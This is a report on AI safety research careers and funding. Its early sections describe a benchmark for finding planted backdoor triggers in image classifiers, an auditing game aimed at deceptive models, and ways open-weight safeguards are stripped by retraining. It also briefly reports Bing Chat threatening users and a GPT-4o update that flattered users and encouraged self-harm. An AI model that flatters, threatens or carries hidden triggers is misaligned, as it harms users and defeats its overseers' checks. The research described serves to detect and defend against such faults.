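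In an interview conducted between the two versions, Filan raised a more basic objection, that these tools can find a trigger only if someone already has a picture containing it. Casper agreed and said an engineer with such pictures might do better just to look at them. He thought the tools could still be useful in court, for example to help show whether a hiring program had relied on an applicant's race.

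### Nine tools that invent pictures

The second group, feature-synthesis tools, builds images from scratch to provoke a particular response, so it doesn't need pictures that contain the trigger. A simple tool starts with a random patch, pastes it onto many photographs, and keeps adjusting it to raise the network's confidence that the photographs show a bullfrog. If the network has learned to label images with smiley faces as bullfrogs, the patch may start to look like a smiley face.

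The researchers tested seven existing tools and two new ones. Each tool made 100 images for each fault, and the researchers kept the ten that worked best. They showed these to people, who had to say which of eight possible triggers the images resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. A thousand people took part, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the images from all nine tools together.

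No tool helped people find the right trigger more than half the time on average. The best three were a method Casper developed with Gabriel Kreiman and Max Nadeau in 2021 and the two new tools, both variants of it. Three others showed no convincing sign of success. People did best when shown the images from all nine tools, but the lead was not statistically significant.

None of the tools revealed the style faults, although the network had learned them well enough that they worked on at least 82 per cent of new images. Methods designed to draw a small object may be bad at describing a texture that covers the whole picture.

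Casper and his co-authors designed both the test and the three tools that did best on it, so the results call for some caution. The conference paper presents the two new tools as a response to the results for the other seven, but the February version traces one of them to a 2022 manuscript. However, the survey participants had no stake in the outcome, and the scores were unflattering. Casper and his co-authors also warned that real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, which networks learn unusually firmly.

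Filan wondered whether such tools should be expected to work at all. The most obvious picture to make a network output "dog" is a picture of a dog, so a tool could correctly produce one without finding the hidden trigger. Casper conceded that these tools were probably too limited to find the most insidious faults.

### What happened to the auditing game

In Hubinger's game, the attacker tries to hide a fault from the auditor, who has to describe it in words. Hubinger wanted to play it with language models, but the benchmark used an image classifier and triggers that most people would recognise. It also replaced the description with a multiple-choice question and gave the tools a large hint by specifying which wrong label to investigate.

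Hubinger ultimately wanted to train an AI system to do the auditing. The researchers took a small step toward this by having CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, answer the survey in place of people, but it did worse than the human participants.

Hubinger was mainly worried about a model that deceives its developers, and Casper told Filan that finding planted faults was a similar problem. The introduction to the conference paper instead justifies the work by pointing to biased data and unfamiliar inputs, an argument a reviewer could accept without having any view about deceptive models.

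Reviewers also affected how the authors presented the work. Casper said some reviewers of the first version had not realised that it made two separate comparisons. The conference version covers the 16 attribution tools in only a short section, with the details in an appendix, and its title refers only to the other group of tools.

### The argument against waiting for evidence

Two years later, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued that governments that wait for strong evidence before regulating AI may make that evidence harder to get. They concluded that the first rules should help people identify, study and debate the risks. They set out 15 goals for such rules and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do more to meet them.

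The argument depends on the evidence being lopsided. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, so they know more about chatbots that insult a group of people than about chatbots that describe its members in subtly different terms. And a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

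Casper and his co-authors also distrust some of the people asking for more evidence. They print three statements about the need for proof before regulation, one each about tobacco, climate change and AI, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also discuss *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, which did not disclose that five of its authors had business ties. One of the five was Percy Liang, who had supervised Jacob Steinhardt's doctorate.

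The best reply is that Bommasani's group could accept most of this. They wanted strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, and they also called for incident reporting and for governments to look into transparency rules. Requiring a company to report accidents commits a government to very little. The disagreement is about more drastic measures, such as blocking a model's release, for which the argument from missing evidence is much weaker. A government that knows the evidence is incomplete still doesn't know how large the unseen danger is or which measure would reduce it, and the same reasoning could support restrictions on almost any suspected harm.

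The tobacco comparison has a similar weakness. By 1965 doctors already had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the industry was denying it. That history is a warning against ignoring existing evidence, not an argument for acting before there is any.

This reply works better for the academics than for the politicians. Governor Gavin Newsom of California called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed an AI bill, SB 1047. It is also unclear when Bommasani's group would have been satisfied. One of their four milestones was a taxonomy of risks, but Casper and colleagues point out that a large one already existed. If nobody has said how much evidence is enough, a government could keep asking for more indefinitely.

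Both sides later made their case to wider audiences. Casper's April 2025 essay "Smokescreen", listed on his AI Frontiers page, repeats the comparison with tobacco for general readers. Bommasani and a larger group published an article in *Science* that year. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites both *Pitfalls* and the *Science* article.

### Models that nobody can recall

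Despite the dispute, Bommasani and Casper worked together on a 22-author paper about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) argues that these models need their own science of safeguards, because the usual safeguards work only while the developer keeps control of the model.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can filter requests, ban people who misuse it and withdraw a bad version. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after it made the model flatter its users and encourage self-harm. It could not have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way. People who download a model can remove its filters and retrain it. Enough retraining can defeat any safeguard, so developers can at best make misuse slow and expensive.

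The paper describes 16 unsolved problems in five areas. The first is whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. In one project, filtering out texts on dangerous biology used less than 1 per cent of the training computation but also removed many harmless documents. An attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

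Another problem is tracing copies of a model. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but it may disappear when someone retrains the model, compresses it or merges it with another.

The researchers also checked what developers reported about their safeguards. They looked at the most downloaded language or multimodal model released in 2025 by each of ten organisations, along with six image and video generators, most of them commonly used to make deepfakes. The table shows how many had technical documents that mentioned each kind of safeguard, however briefly.

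| Safeguard | Language and multimodal models (of 10) | Image and video generators (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing harmful training data | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing what the model does after tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 | 0 |

Casper and colleagues suggest that developers whose documents don't mention these safeguards may not use them, may use them without saying so, or may be waiting for methods that work. An outsider can't tell which, and *Pitfalls* called for reporting rules to fill this kind of gap.

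The technical side of this work continues Casper's MIT research on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Of the two governance papers, *Pitfalls* is an argument about a public controversy, and *Open Technical Problems* is a research agenda with a survey of company documents. Neither turns a forum idea into a model or an experiment. Four of the agenda's authors were at the UK AI Security Institute, where Casper had been a research resident during his doctorate, so some of its potential users helped write it.

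### The post at Harvard

In autumn 2025 Casper announced on Bluesky that he was looking for a faculty job in computer science. In 2026 he moved to a policy school, Harvard Kennedy School. The school's page *Stephen Casper* lists him as an assistant professor, which is normally a tenure-track post, and as a faculty affiliate of Harvard's engineering school.

The same page says that he "never has and never will work for big tech", which is unusual in an academic biography but consistent with his earlier criticism of other researchers' undisclosed business ties. Berkman Klein Center's *Stephen Casper* lists a second affiliation, with Harvard's centre for the study of the internet and society. It also links to a May 2026 article for RAND, a policy research organisation, in which Casper and others discuss how to evaluate open-weight models. Casper's colleagues at the Kennedy School study government,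 and unlike Hadfield-Menell, whose post is in engineering, he now has to interest officials as well as conference reviewers.

He also worked with junior researchers from outside his own university well before he became a professor. Four of the February 2023 benchmark paper's five lead authors were at Tsinghua or Peking University, and a Stanford programme on existential risk supported them. By late 2025 Casper led a research stream for MATS and mentored for the ERA Fellowship and GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Kyle O'Brien, second author on the open-weight paper, listed the ERA Fellowship as his affiliation.

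The MATS stream has continued since the move and is now in Boston. MATS's page *Stephen Casper (Cas)* lists projects on safeguards that "run deep", open-weight models, and how well companies and national AI institutes govern the technology. Casper looks for people who have led projects before and think critically about whether their work matters. He also counts an interest in academia in an applicant's favour, which suggests he hopes some will become academics too.

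Harvard's pages don't include a name for Casper's lab or list any doctoral students. It is also unclear from them whether his affiliation with the engineering school allows him to supervise doctorates in computer science. If it doesn't, any doctoral students he takes on may train in public policy, and the next generation in this lineage may not be computer scientists.

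## Where graduates went and how universities hired them

In September 2026 CHAI listed 15 former doctoral students among its alumni. Three held professorships, five worked for non-profits and seven worked for companies.

| Employer | Number | Former students |
|---|---|---|
| University (as professors) | 3 | Dorsa Sadigh, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jaime Fernández Fisac |
| Non-profit | 5 | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Daniel Filan (MATS), Lawrence Chan (METR) |
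| Company | 7 | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

The count includes everyone listed as a CHAI PhD student in their alumni entry, grouped by the job title given there. FAR.AI is a safety research organisation that Gleave founded, and METR tests what AI models can do.

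### Checking the count

CHAI does not update these entries often. Hadfield-Menell's still lists him as starting at MIT in July 2021, and Chan's lists him as a doctoral student. Andrea Bajcsy is missing, although Russell named her in 2023 as a recent graduate with a professorship at Carnegie Mellon. Paria Rashidinejad graduated at about the same time, but CHAI lists her as a current research fellow. Including both would bring the count to four professors out of 17. The split between non-profits and companies is also uncertain. Russell called FAR.AI a research company in his 2023 report, and counting it that way would put three people at non-profits and nine at companies.

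Sadigh and Hendrycks are on the list even though their advisers came from groups other than CHAI. CHAI names Russell as an adviser to only five of the 15 graduates, and only one of those five, Hadfield-Menell, became a professor. Two more of Russell's students finished in 2026. According to BAIR (2026), the Berkeley AI lab that CHAI belongs to, Hanlin Zhu went to OpenAI and Niklas Lauffer went to Google DeepMind. Lauffer had worked on AI safety, while Zhu had studied how language models reason.

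Professorships are scarce for everyone, though. Of the 37 people in BAIR's class of 2026, two listed a professorship as their next job, one at Chicago and one at UCLA, and neither was Russell's student. About a dozen were still looking for work, and a few were starting fellowships that may lead to professorships. CHAI's share of three in 15 does not look low by comparison, although the comparison is rough because its alumni have had longer to find posts.

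Five of the 15 left CHAI by 2020, and three of those five are professors. None of the other ten is a professor, though counting Bajcsy would make it one in 11. Some of the ten finished only in 2023 or 2024 and could still move to a university, but Sadigh and Fisac had university posts within about two years of their doctorates. Later graduates also had choices that those two lacked, since FAR.AI, METR and the Center for AI Safety all opened after 2020 and the large AI companies were hiring for their own safety teams.

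CHAI's former postdoctoral researchers did better. Karthika Mohan became an assistant professor at Oregon State, and Sadigh's former student Erdem Bıyık became one at the University of Southern California. Neither earned a doctorate at Berkeley. People who become postdocs usually want an academic career already, so CHAI deserves little credit for giving them the idea.

### Graduates who worked on forum ideas

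Rohin Shah was probably the CHAI student best known to forum readers. Shah began a doctorate on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs) and joined CHAI in the fourth year, after becoming convinced that safe, aligned AI was important. Shah's weekly *Alignment Newsletter* had more than 600 subscribers. After the doctorate, Shah joined DeepMind's safety team. Lawrence Chan, who posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, worked at Redwood Research and then METR.

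Alex Turner, a CHAI research fellow in 2022 and 2023, had tried to turn an informal idea into mathematics before arriving. *May 2021* (2021), a list of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on the far future, includes $30,000 for Turner to formalise "the side effect avoidance problem". The problem is how to stop an AI system from doing damage that its designers never thought to forbid, such as knocking over a vase while making coffee. It was one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so Turner's project tried to formalise an informal idea as directly as most projects in the university labs did. At CHAI, Turner studied how rewards shape what a system comes to value, such as how points in the game Pac-Man might produce an internal rule to move away from a nearby ghost. Turner then went to Google DeepMind.

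Gleave and Hendrycks are less clear examples. Gleave devised a way to measure how different two reward functions are, and showed that a player in a simulated contest can beat a skilled opponent by behaving in a way that looks random. Hendrycks measured how well models perform in unfamiliar situations and how closely they match human values. Their subjects interest forum readers, but conference reviewers could judge the work without knowing about the forums. Both men went on to run their own organisations, with much of a professor's freedom to choose topics and staff.

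Most of the graduates closest to the forums went elsewhere, but this does not show that forum ideas kept anyone from being hired by a university. Hadfield-Menell turned a MIRI report into the off-switch game, Krueger posted on the forums before Cambridge hired him, and Casper wrote a twelve-part forum series as a student. All three are now professors. Sadigh, Fisac and Bajcsy, who worked on robots and did not need forum ideas, are also professors.

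There is also no sign that Shah, Gleave, Hendrycks or Turner applied for a professorship and failed to get one. Shah had argued publicly that industry was the better place to do research. Gleave, who assessed grants for the Long-Term Future Fund while still a student at CHAI, wrote in 2021 that more safety researchers were graduating and that many were interested in faculty posts. If he was right, quite a few of those interested either changed their minds or didn't get an offer, but nobody has recorded which.

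Some people tried to make forum ideas precise without a university. The same list of grants includes $60,000 for Adam Shimi, who had a doctorate in distributed computing and had been posting on the Alignment Forum. Shimi planned to spend a year formalising "goal-directedness", the property that makes it useful to describe a system as pursuing a goal. Gleave liked the plan but set a high bar for such grants, because it is hard to do good research alone. The fund paid partly because Evan Hubinger was giving Shimi about an hour of guidance a week, roughly what many doctoral students get from an adviser.

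### How the professors described their work

The professors are mostly in ordinary technical departments, with the exception of Casper, who is in public policy. Fisac is in electrical engineering, Sadigh has posts in computer science and electrical engineering, and Steinhardt is partly in statistics. Hadfield-Menell is in MIT's faculty of artificial intelligence and decision-making.

Several of them described their work in terms that those departments already used. Hadfield-Menell's thesis, which CHAI announced in 2021, was about "the principal-agent alignment problem". In economics, a principal is someone who gets another person to act for them but can't fully monitor or control that person. A homeowner who hires a builder is a principal, and on this view so is someone who gives instructions to a machine. The title linked the word "alignment" to a problem that economists had studied for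 decades. Fisac worked on collision avoidance, and Sadigh's stated aim is "safe and adaptive human-robot interaction". Sadigh has won early-career awards from the National Science Foundation and the US Air Force's research office, along with faculty awards from Google and Amazon. These funders didn't have to believe in dangerous superintelligence to see the value of robots that avoid hitting people.

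Krueger was blunter, writing in a Future of Life Institute profile while at Cambridge that the primary goal of his work was "to increase AI existential safety", meaning to lower the chance that AI destroys humanity. The institute funds work on that risk, so this was a friendly audience. More surprisingly, his later employers repeated the message, though he recalled that researchers had been afraid to raise the subject in 2012. Mila's *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair* says that his work helps to reduce existential risks from AI, "including the risk of human extinction". CIFAR, whose chairs the Canadian government funds, describes his work similarly.

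These announcements are good evidence that Mila and CIFAR were comfortable with Krueger's reasons for doing the work. They are weaker evidence about hiring, because the university had already appointed him. Thesis titles and public profiles may also differ from the research statements that candidates send to hiring committees, since a candidate can sincerely discuss extinction on a forum and robustness in an interview.

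### Whether job advertisements named AI safety

On 22 December 2023, *Three faculty positions at Université de Montréal & Mila* (Lacoste-Julien, 2023) advertised a tenure-track post in "robust, reasoning and responsible AI", which it defined as including AI safety, robust control and probabilistic machine learning. Applications were due two weeks later. Krueger joined the department in 2024, and Schmidt Sciences gives his title as assistant professor in Robust, Reasoning and Responsible AI. The matching title makes it likely that he got this post, although the university has not published a record of the search.

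Other advertisements used the word "safety" more loosely or not at all:

- NYU's *Tenure-Track Positions in Computer Science 10-2022* (2022) invited candidates in every area of computer science and gave AI, systems, theory and scientific computing as its priorities.
- The University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence (Tenure Track)* (2025) asked for expertise in AI for cybersecurity, or in "trustworthiness, explainability, or fairness".
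- Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society*, for a post starting in September 2026, has a heading for "AI Safety & Trustworthiness". Under it are adversarial AI, secure systems, the integrity of online platforms and the detection of bots.
- UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML*, which is undated, asks for work on the "interpretability and controllability of AI systems" and on security, privacy and safety.

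The Binghamton post shows why counting the phrase "AI safety" would be misleading. A researcher who detects fake accounts on social media would fit the description well, while one who works on the shutdown problem would have to argue that their work counts as robust systems. The Irvine advertisement never uses the word "alignment", but its term "controllability" describes the off-switch game better than anything in Binghamton's list.

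CHAI has put "AI Safety" in a job title. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) advertised the post in February 2026 with a salary between $124,200 and $156,000. It is a research job with a one-year term rather than a professorship.

These advertisements are too few to show a trend. None is older than October 2022, by which time MIT, Princeton and Cambridge had already hired Hadfield-Menell, Fisac and Krueger. It is unclear whether the advertisements for those three posts mentioned safety. A broad advertisement doesn't imply reluctance either, since a department that invites applications in all of AI may be willing to interview an alignment researcher. If an advertisement does name safety, the department may already have someone in mind.

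### What candidates and committees have reported

Candidates who write publicly about faculty searches tend to be the ones who got a job, and few of them worked on alignment. Asai (2025), who researches language models rather than safety, described applying to about 20 universities in *Note from my 2024-2025 academic job search*, sometimes to more than one department at the same university. Some applications went to electrical engineering and information science departments, but nearly all the interview invitations came from computer science. Asai went through the same stages as Yadav, at about the same time. The account is useful mainly as a baseline. If a strong candidate in a fashionable field sends out 20 applications, an alignment researcher who hears nothing from ten departments has no particular reason to suspect prejudice.

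Alignment researchers have written about job searches too, but mostly about jobs outside universities. In a February entry of *job diary*, Liu (2026), then three months from finishing a doctorate, called the search for alignment work "super challenging". Liu stressed how much engineering skill the work requires and did not blame anyone's attitude to safety. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* is by someone who applied for several safety jobs in 2022 and later ran hiring for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The writer accepted many applicants who had looked mediocre on paper and turned down many who had looked good.

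Those employers want something different from what universities want. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, mostly in technical safety. It mainly found that organisations lacked senior people to supervise newcomers, so they hired only those who needed little supervision. The best recommendation was having already worked with someone on the team. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, one interviewee said, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Alex Aiken discounted advisers' letters at Stanford for much the same reason, but he trusted outsiders instead, whereas safety organisations trust safety researchers they already know.

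The interviewees also complained that three-month fellowships were too short to show whether someone could work independently. A doctorate is far longer, so it should be a better test. If safety organisations ignore references from doctoral advisers, they may be missing useful information, or they may have learned that advisers will not share it.

No member of a hiring committee seems to have published an account of judging an alignment candidate. The closest thing is a LessWrong remark by a former Yale undergraduate, who said that one of the professors most involved in hiring there specifically wanted to recruit AI safety researchers but might not really have known what AI safety was. This account is second-hand and concerns one department. A committee that wants to hire in AI safety without knowing the field may be disappointed to find that a candidate studies AI systems that don't exist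 yet.

Universities do not publish lists of applicants, so nobody can calculate how often safety candidates succeed. Nine hires, for example, would suggest that departments were eager for these candidates if 12 had applied, but not if 200 had. Even a search with a known outcome is hard to interpret. Casper said he was looking for a computer science post and took one in a policy school, but he may have preferred it, and there is no public record of any department turning him down.

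### Grants for Krueger's first lab

Donors who worried about advanced AI funded some of the new labs, and the records for Krueger's lab at Cambridge are unusually detailed. The Long-Term Future Fund gave the lab $200,000 for computing in February 2021. According to the fund's record, the money was also for doctoral students, and Krueger could spend it as he liked.

In assessing the application, Gleave explained what the money was for. The Cambridge lab Krueger was joining had about two graphics processors per student, the chips used to train neural networks, spread across small machines. Overseas students could get little British funding, and Krueger had received his job offer after many of that year's deadlines. Unrestricted money would let him quickly make offers to students whom other universities were also pursuing.

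Gleave also made a general case for such labs. In 2021, he thought CHAI was the only university lab with enough people working on technical AI safety to sustain itself. Students who cared about safety often ended up in labs that worked on something else, and he had been advising applicants to choose a good programme over a relevant topic. With more safety labs, students would not have to make that choice, and graduates of those labs would save six months to a year of reading that they would otherwise have to do after the doctorate.

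Gleave thought that the largest benefit might come from attracting students who had never thought about safety, but he was less sure of this. A forum user later reported hearing that most members of Krueger's lab had gone to Cambridge specifically to work on safety with him. If so, the lab did more to help people already interested in safety than to interest new people in it. Gleave also worried that supervisors might soon be plentiful, which would make one more lab matter less. More than four years later, MATS Research found a shortage of senior people, which suggests that this has not happened.

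The Long-Term Future Fund expected to get up to $120,000 back, because it had agreed with another donor group that the first $120,000 of any grant that group made to Krueger would go to the fund. The group did make a grant, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists as $1 million for Krueger's lab from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a further $250,000 over four years. If all three grants went through, the lab received $1.45 million, or $1.33 million if $120,000 went back to the fund.

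These donors had ties to the forums. Tallinn's grants in that round included $1,055,000 for LessWrong, slightly more than for Krueger's lab, and $898,000 for Krueger's co-author Andrew Critch at CHAI. Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, helped choose grants for both funds, and Hubinger was a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. So some of the people who ran the forums and wrote for them also helped decide which university labs to support. The grant to Krueger's lab does not show that the whole community backed him, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund deliberately favours grants that one adviser is excited about over grants that everyone quite likes.

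This money can't explain why Cambridge hired Krueger, because it came after his appointment. Gleave described him as newly appointed, and Open Philanthropy already called him a professor. There is no evidence that Cambridge hired him in the hope of such grants, though a department might do so. A forum user once suggested that a good alignment professor would have little trouble raising money from donors in the effective altruism movement, which overlaps with the forums. The grants may have helped Krueger three years later, when he applied to Montreal with an established lab.

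### Fellowships for professors and students

Hadfield-Menell's Schmidt Sciences fellowship also came too late to affect his hiring. It funded work close to CHAI's original subject. Schmidt Sciences describes a project to build systems that stay uncertain about rewards and adjust the range of rewards they consider according to how much they can affect the world. A robot that could change its list of possible preferences might notice that the right ones were missing.

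Krueger has a project in another Schmidt Sciences programme, on what he calls "semantic test set contamination". Developers try to keep test questions out of a model's training data, since a model that has seen the answers will look more able than it is. They can remove exact copies fairly easily, but reworded versions are harder to find. Krueger's project, which began after he had moved to Montreal, will study whether these reworded questions make test results unreliable.

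Funding for doctoral students comes earlier and could make more difference. SCAI reports that the Future of Life Institute supported Casper's doctorate through its Vitalik Buterin Fellowship. Open Philanthropy gave fellowships to Lauro Langosco, one of Krueger's students at Cambridge, and to Johannes Treutlein, who was about to start at Berkeley. A student with a fellowship relies less on the adviser's grants, and so has less need to work on what those grants fund. That freedom may matter more than the money to a student who wants to test a forum idea.

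The Long-Term Future Fund gave Amon Elders $250,000 for a doctorate in AI at Oxford. Elders came from outside Britain and was not eligible for most scholarships, so having the money was important in getting an offer. Gleave thought such cases were rare because most good students find funding somewhere. He suspected that those who ask a small charity for it are often people other funders have rejected.

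The fund also topped up the incomes of students who already had places. One Oxford student lived on £15,000 a year and planned to spend the extra on a home office, a cleaner, meals that need no cooking and similar things. Gleave estimated that $20,000 a year would buy two to eight more hours of work a week, or 100 to 400 hours over 50 weeks, at $50 to $200 an hour. He was very happy to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time but unsure about paying $200.

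A student's record during the doctorate strongly affects later jobs, and Gleave thought this was especially true of faculty posts. An extra paper might therefore help a student become a professor some years later. But funders give fellowships to students they already consider promising, so Casper might well have become a professor without the Buterin money. There is no group of similar students without fellowships to compare him with.

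### Canadian money that came before the job

Outside money probably helped create Krueger's job in Montreal. IVADO, a consortium of universities in Quebec, runs a programme on robust, reasoning and responsible AI, three words that also appear in Krueger's title. According to IVADO's *Professors shaping the future of artificial intelligence in Canada* (2025), a federal research fund pays for the programme and enables the universities to hire new professors. Each new professor receives up to $300,000 (presumably Canadian) to start a lab. Universities apply on behalf of their candidates. IVADO lists Krueger among its professors from 2024.

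More than 40 professors will benefit from this money, including two political scientists and a specialist in teaching visual arts, so it was not meant only for people who worry about extinction. Safety was one of several subjects it covered, which allowed the university to choose Krueger. Donors from the alignment world had paid for much of his first lab, but they apparently had nothing to do with this funding.

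It is less certain that Krueger's CIFAR chair played a part in his hiring. The chairs provide long-term research money and pay for training students. He received his in 2025, a year after arriving, so the award itself could not have influenced the university's decision. But Lacoste-Julien's 2023 advertisement for the job said that the person hired might be eligible for a chair. That possibility could have made the post more attractive to Krueger and made him cheaper for the university.

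Cam Linke, who heads the Edmonton AI institute Amii, said in University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* that expanding the chairs programme would give universities "much needed support" in recruiting. His institute benefits from the money, but the claim is plausible. *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that the chairs help universities pay for professors and their labs, and that 143 researchers held one. *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI talent* (Davidson, 2026) put the latest round at 42 new or renewed chairs, or about $570,000 each.

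The chairs are open to AI researchers whether or not they work on safety. Zhijing Jin, who was appointed to one at about the same time as Krueger, said in CIFAR's *Advancing AI research in Canada* (2025) that her main project was a system that analyses data and tests hypotheses as a scientist would. Most of the researchers Mila congratulated alongside Krueger had been there for years and were having their chairs renewed. The programme shows that Canada wanted AI professors and was willing to let one of them work on extinction risk.

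### Safety hires from other groups

Universities have also hired safety researchers with no connection to CHAI or Krueger's labs. Shi Feng was a postdoctoral researcher at NYU under He He and Sam Bowman, and is now an assistant professor at George Washington University. NYU's *PhD Advisors* lists Bowman's subjects as AI evaluations and AI safety. Bowman earned his doctorate in linguistics in 2016 and made his name in language research. He took up safety when he was already an established professor, so he did not have to persuade a hiring committee that alignment was a respectable subject. Professors in his position can supervise safety researchers without waiting for a new generation to win posts. However, Bowman is on leave for 2025–26, so NYU has one fewer such supervisor for now.

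In Germany, the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen has recruited group leaders who work on safety, including Jonas Geiping, who came from a postdoc at the University of Maryland, and Maksym Andriushchenko, who has a doctorate from EPFL in Lausanne. Both were already known for work on attacks against neural networks, which machine-learning conferences had accepted for years before most reviewers had heard of alignment. A group leader runs a lab much as a professor does, but at a research institute rather than in a university department, so these appointments are weak evidence about what university committees want.

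Alumni of Feng's old group at NYU split the same way as CHAI's. The group's three doctoral graduates of 2024 went to Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, while all three of its former postdoctoral researchers became assistant professors, at George Washington, Purdue and NYU Shanghai. Companies can offer new graduates far more money and computing power than universities can, and those who take a postdoctoral post have usually chosen to turn that down. The split may therefore have more to do with what the graduates wanted than with whom universities would hire.
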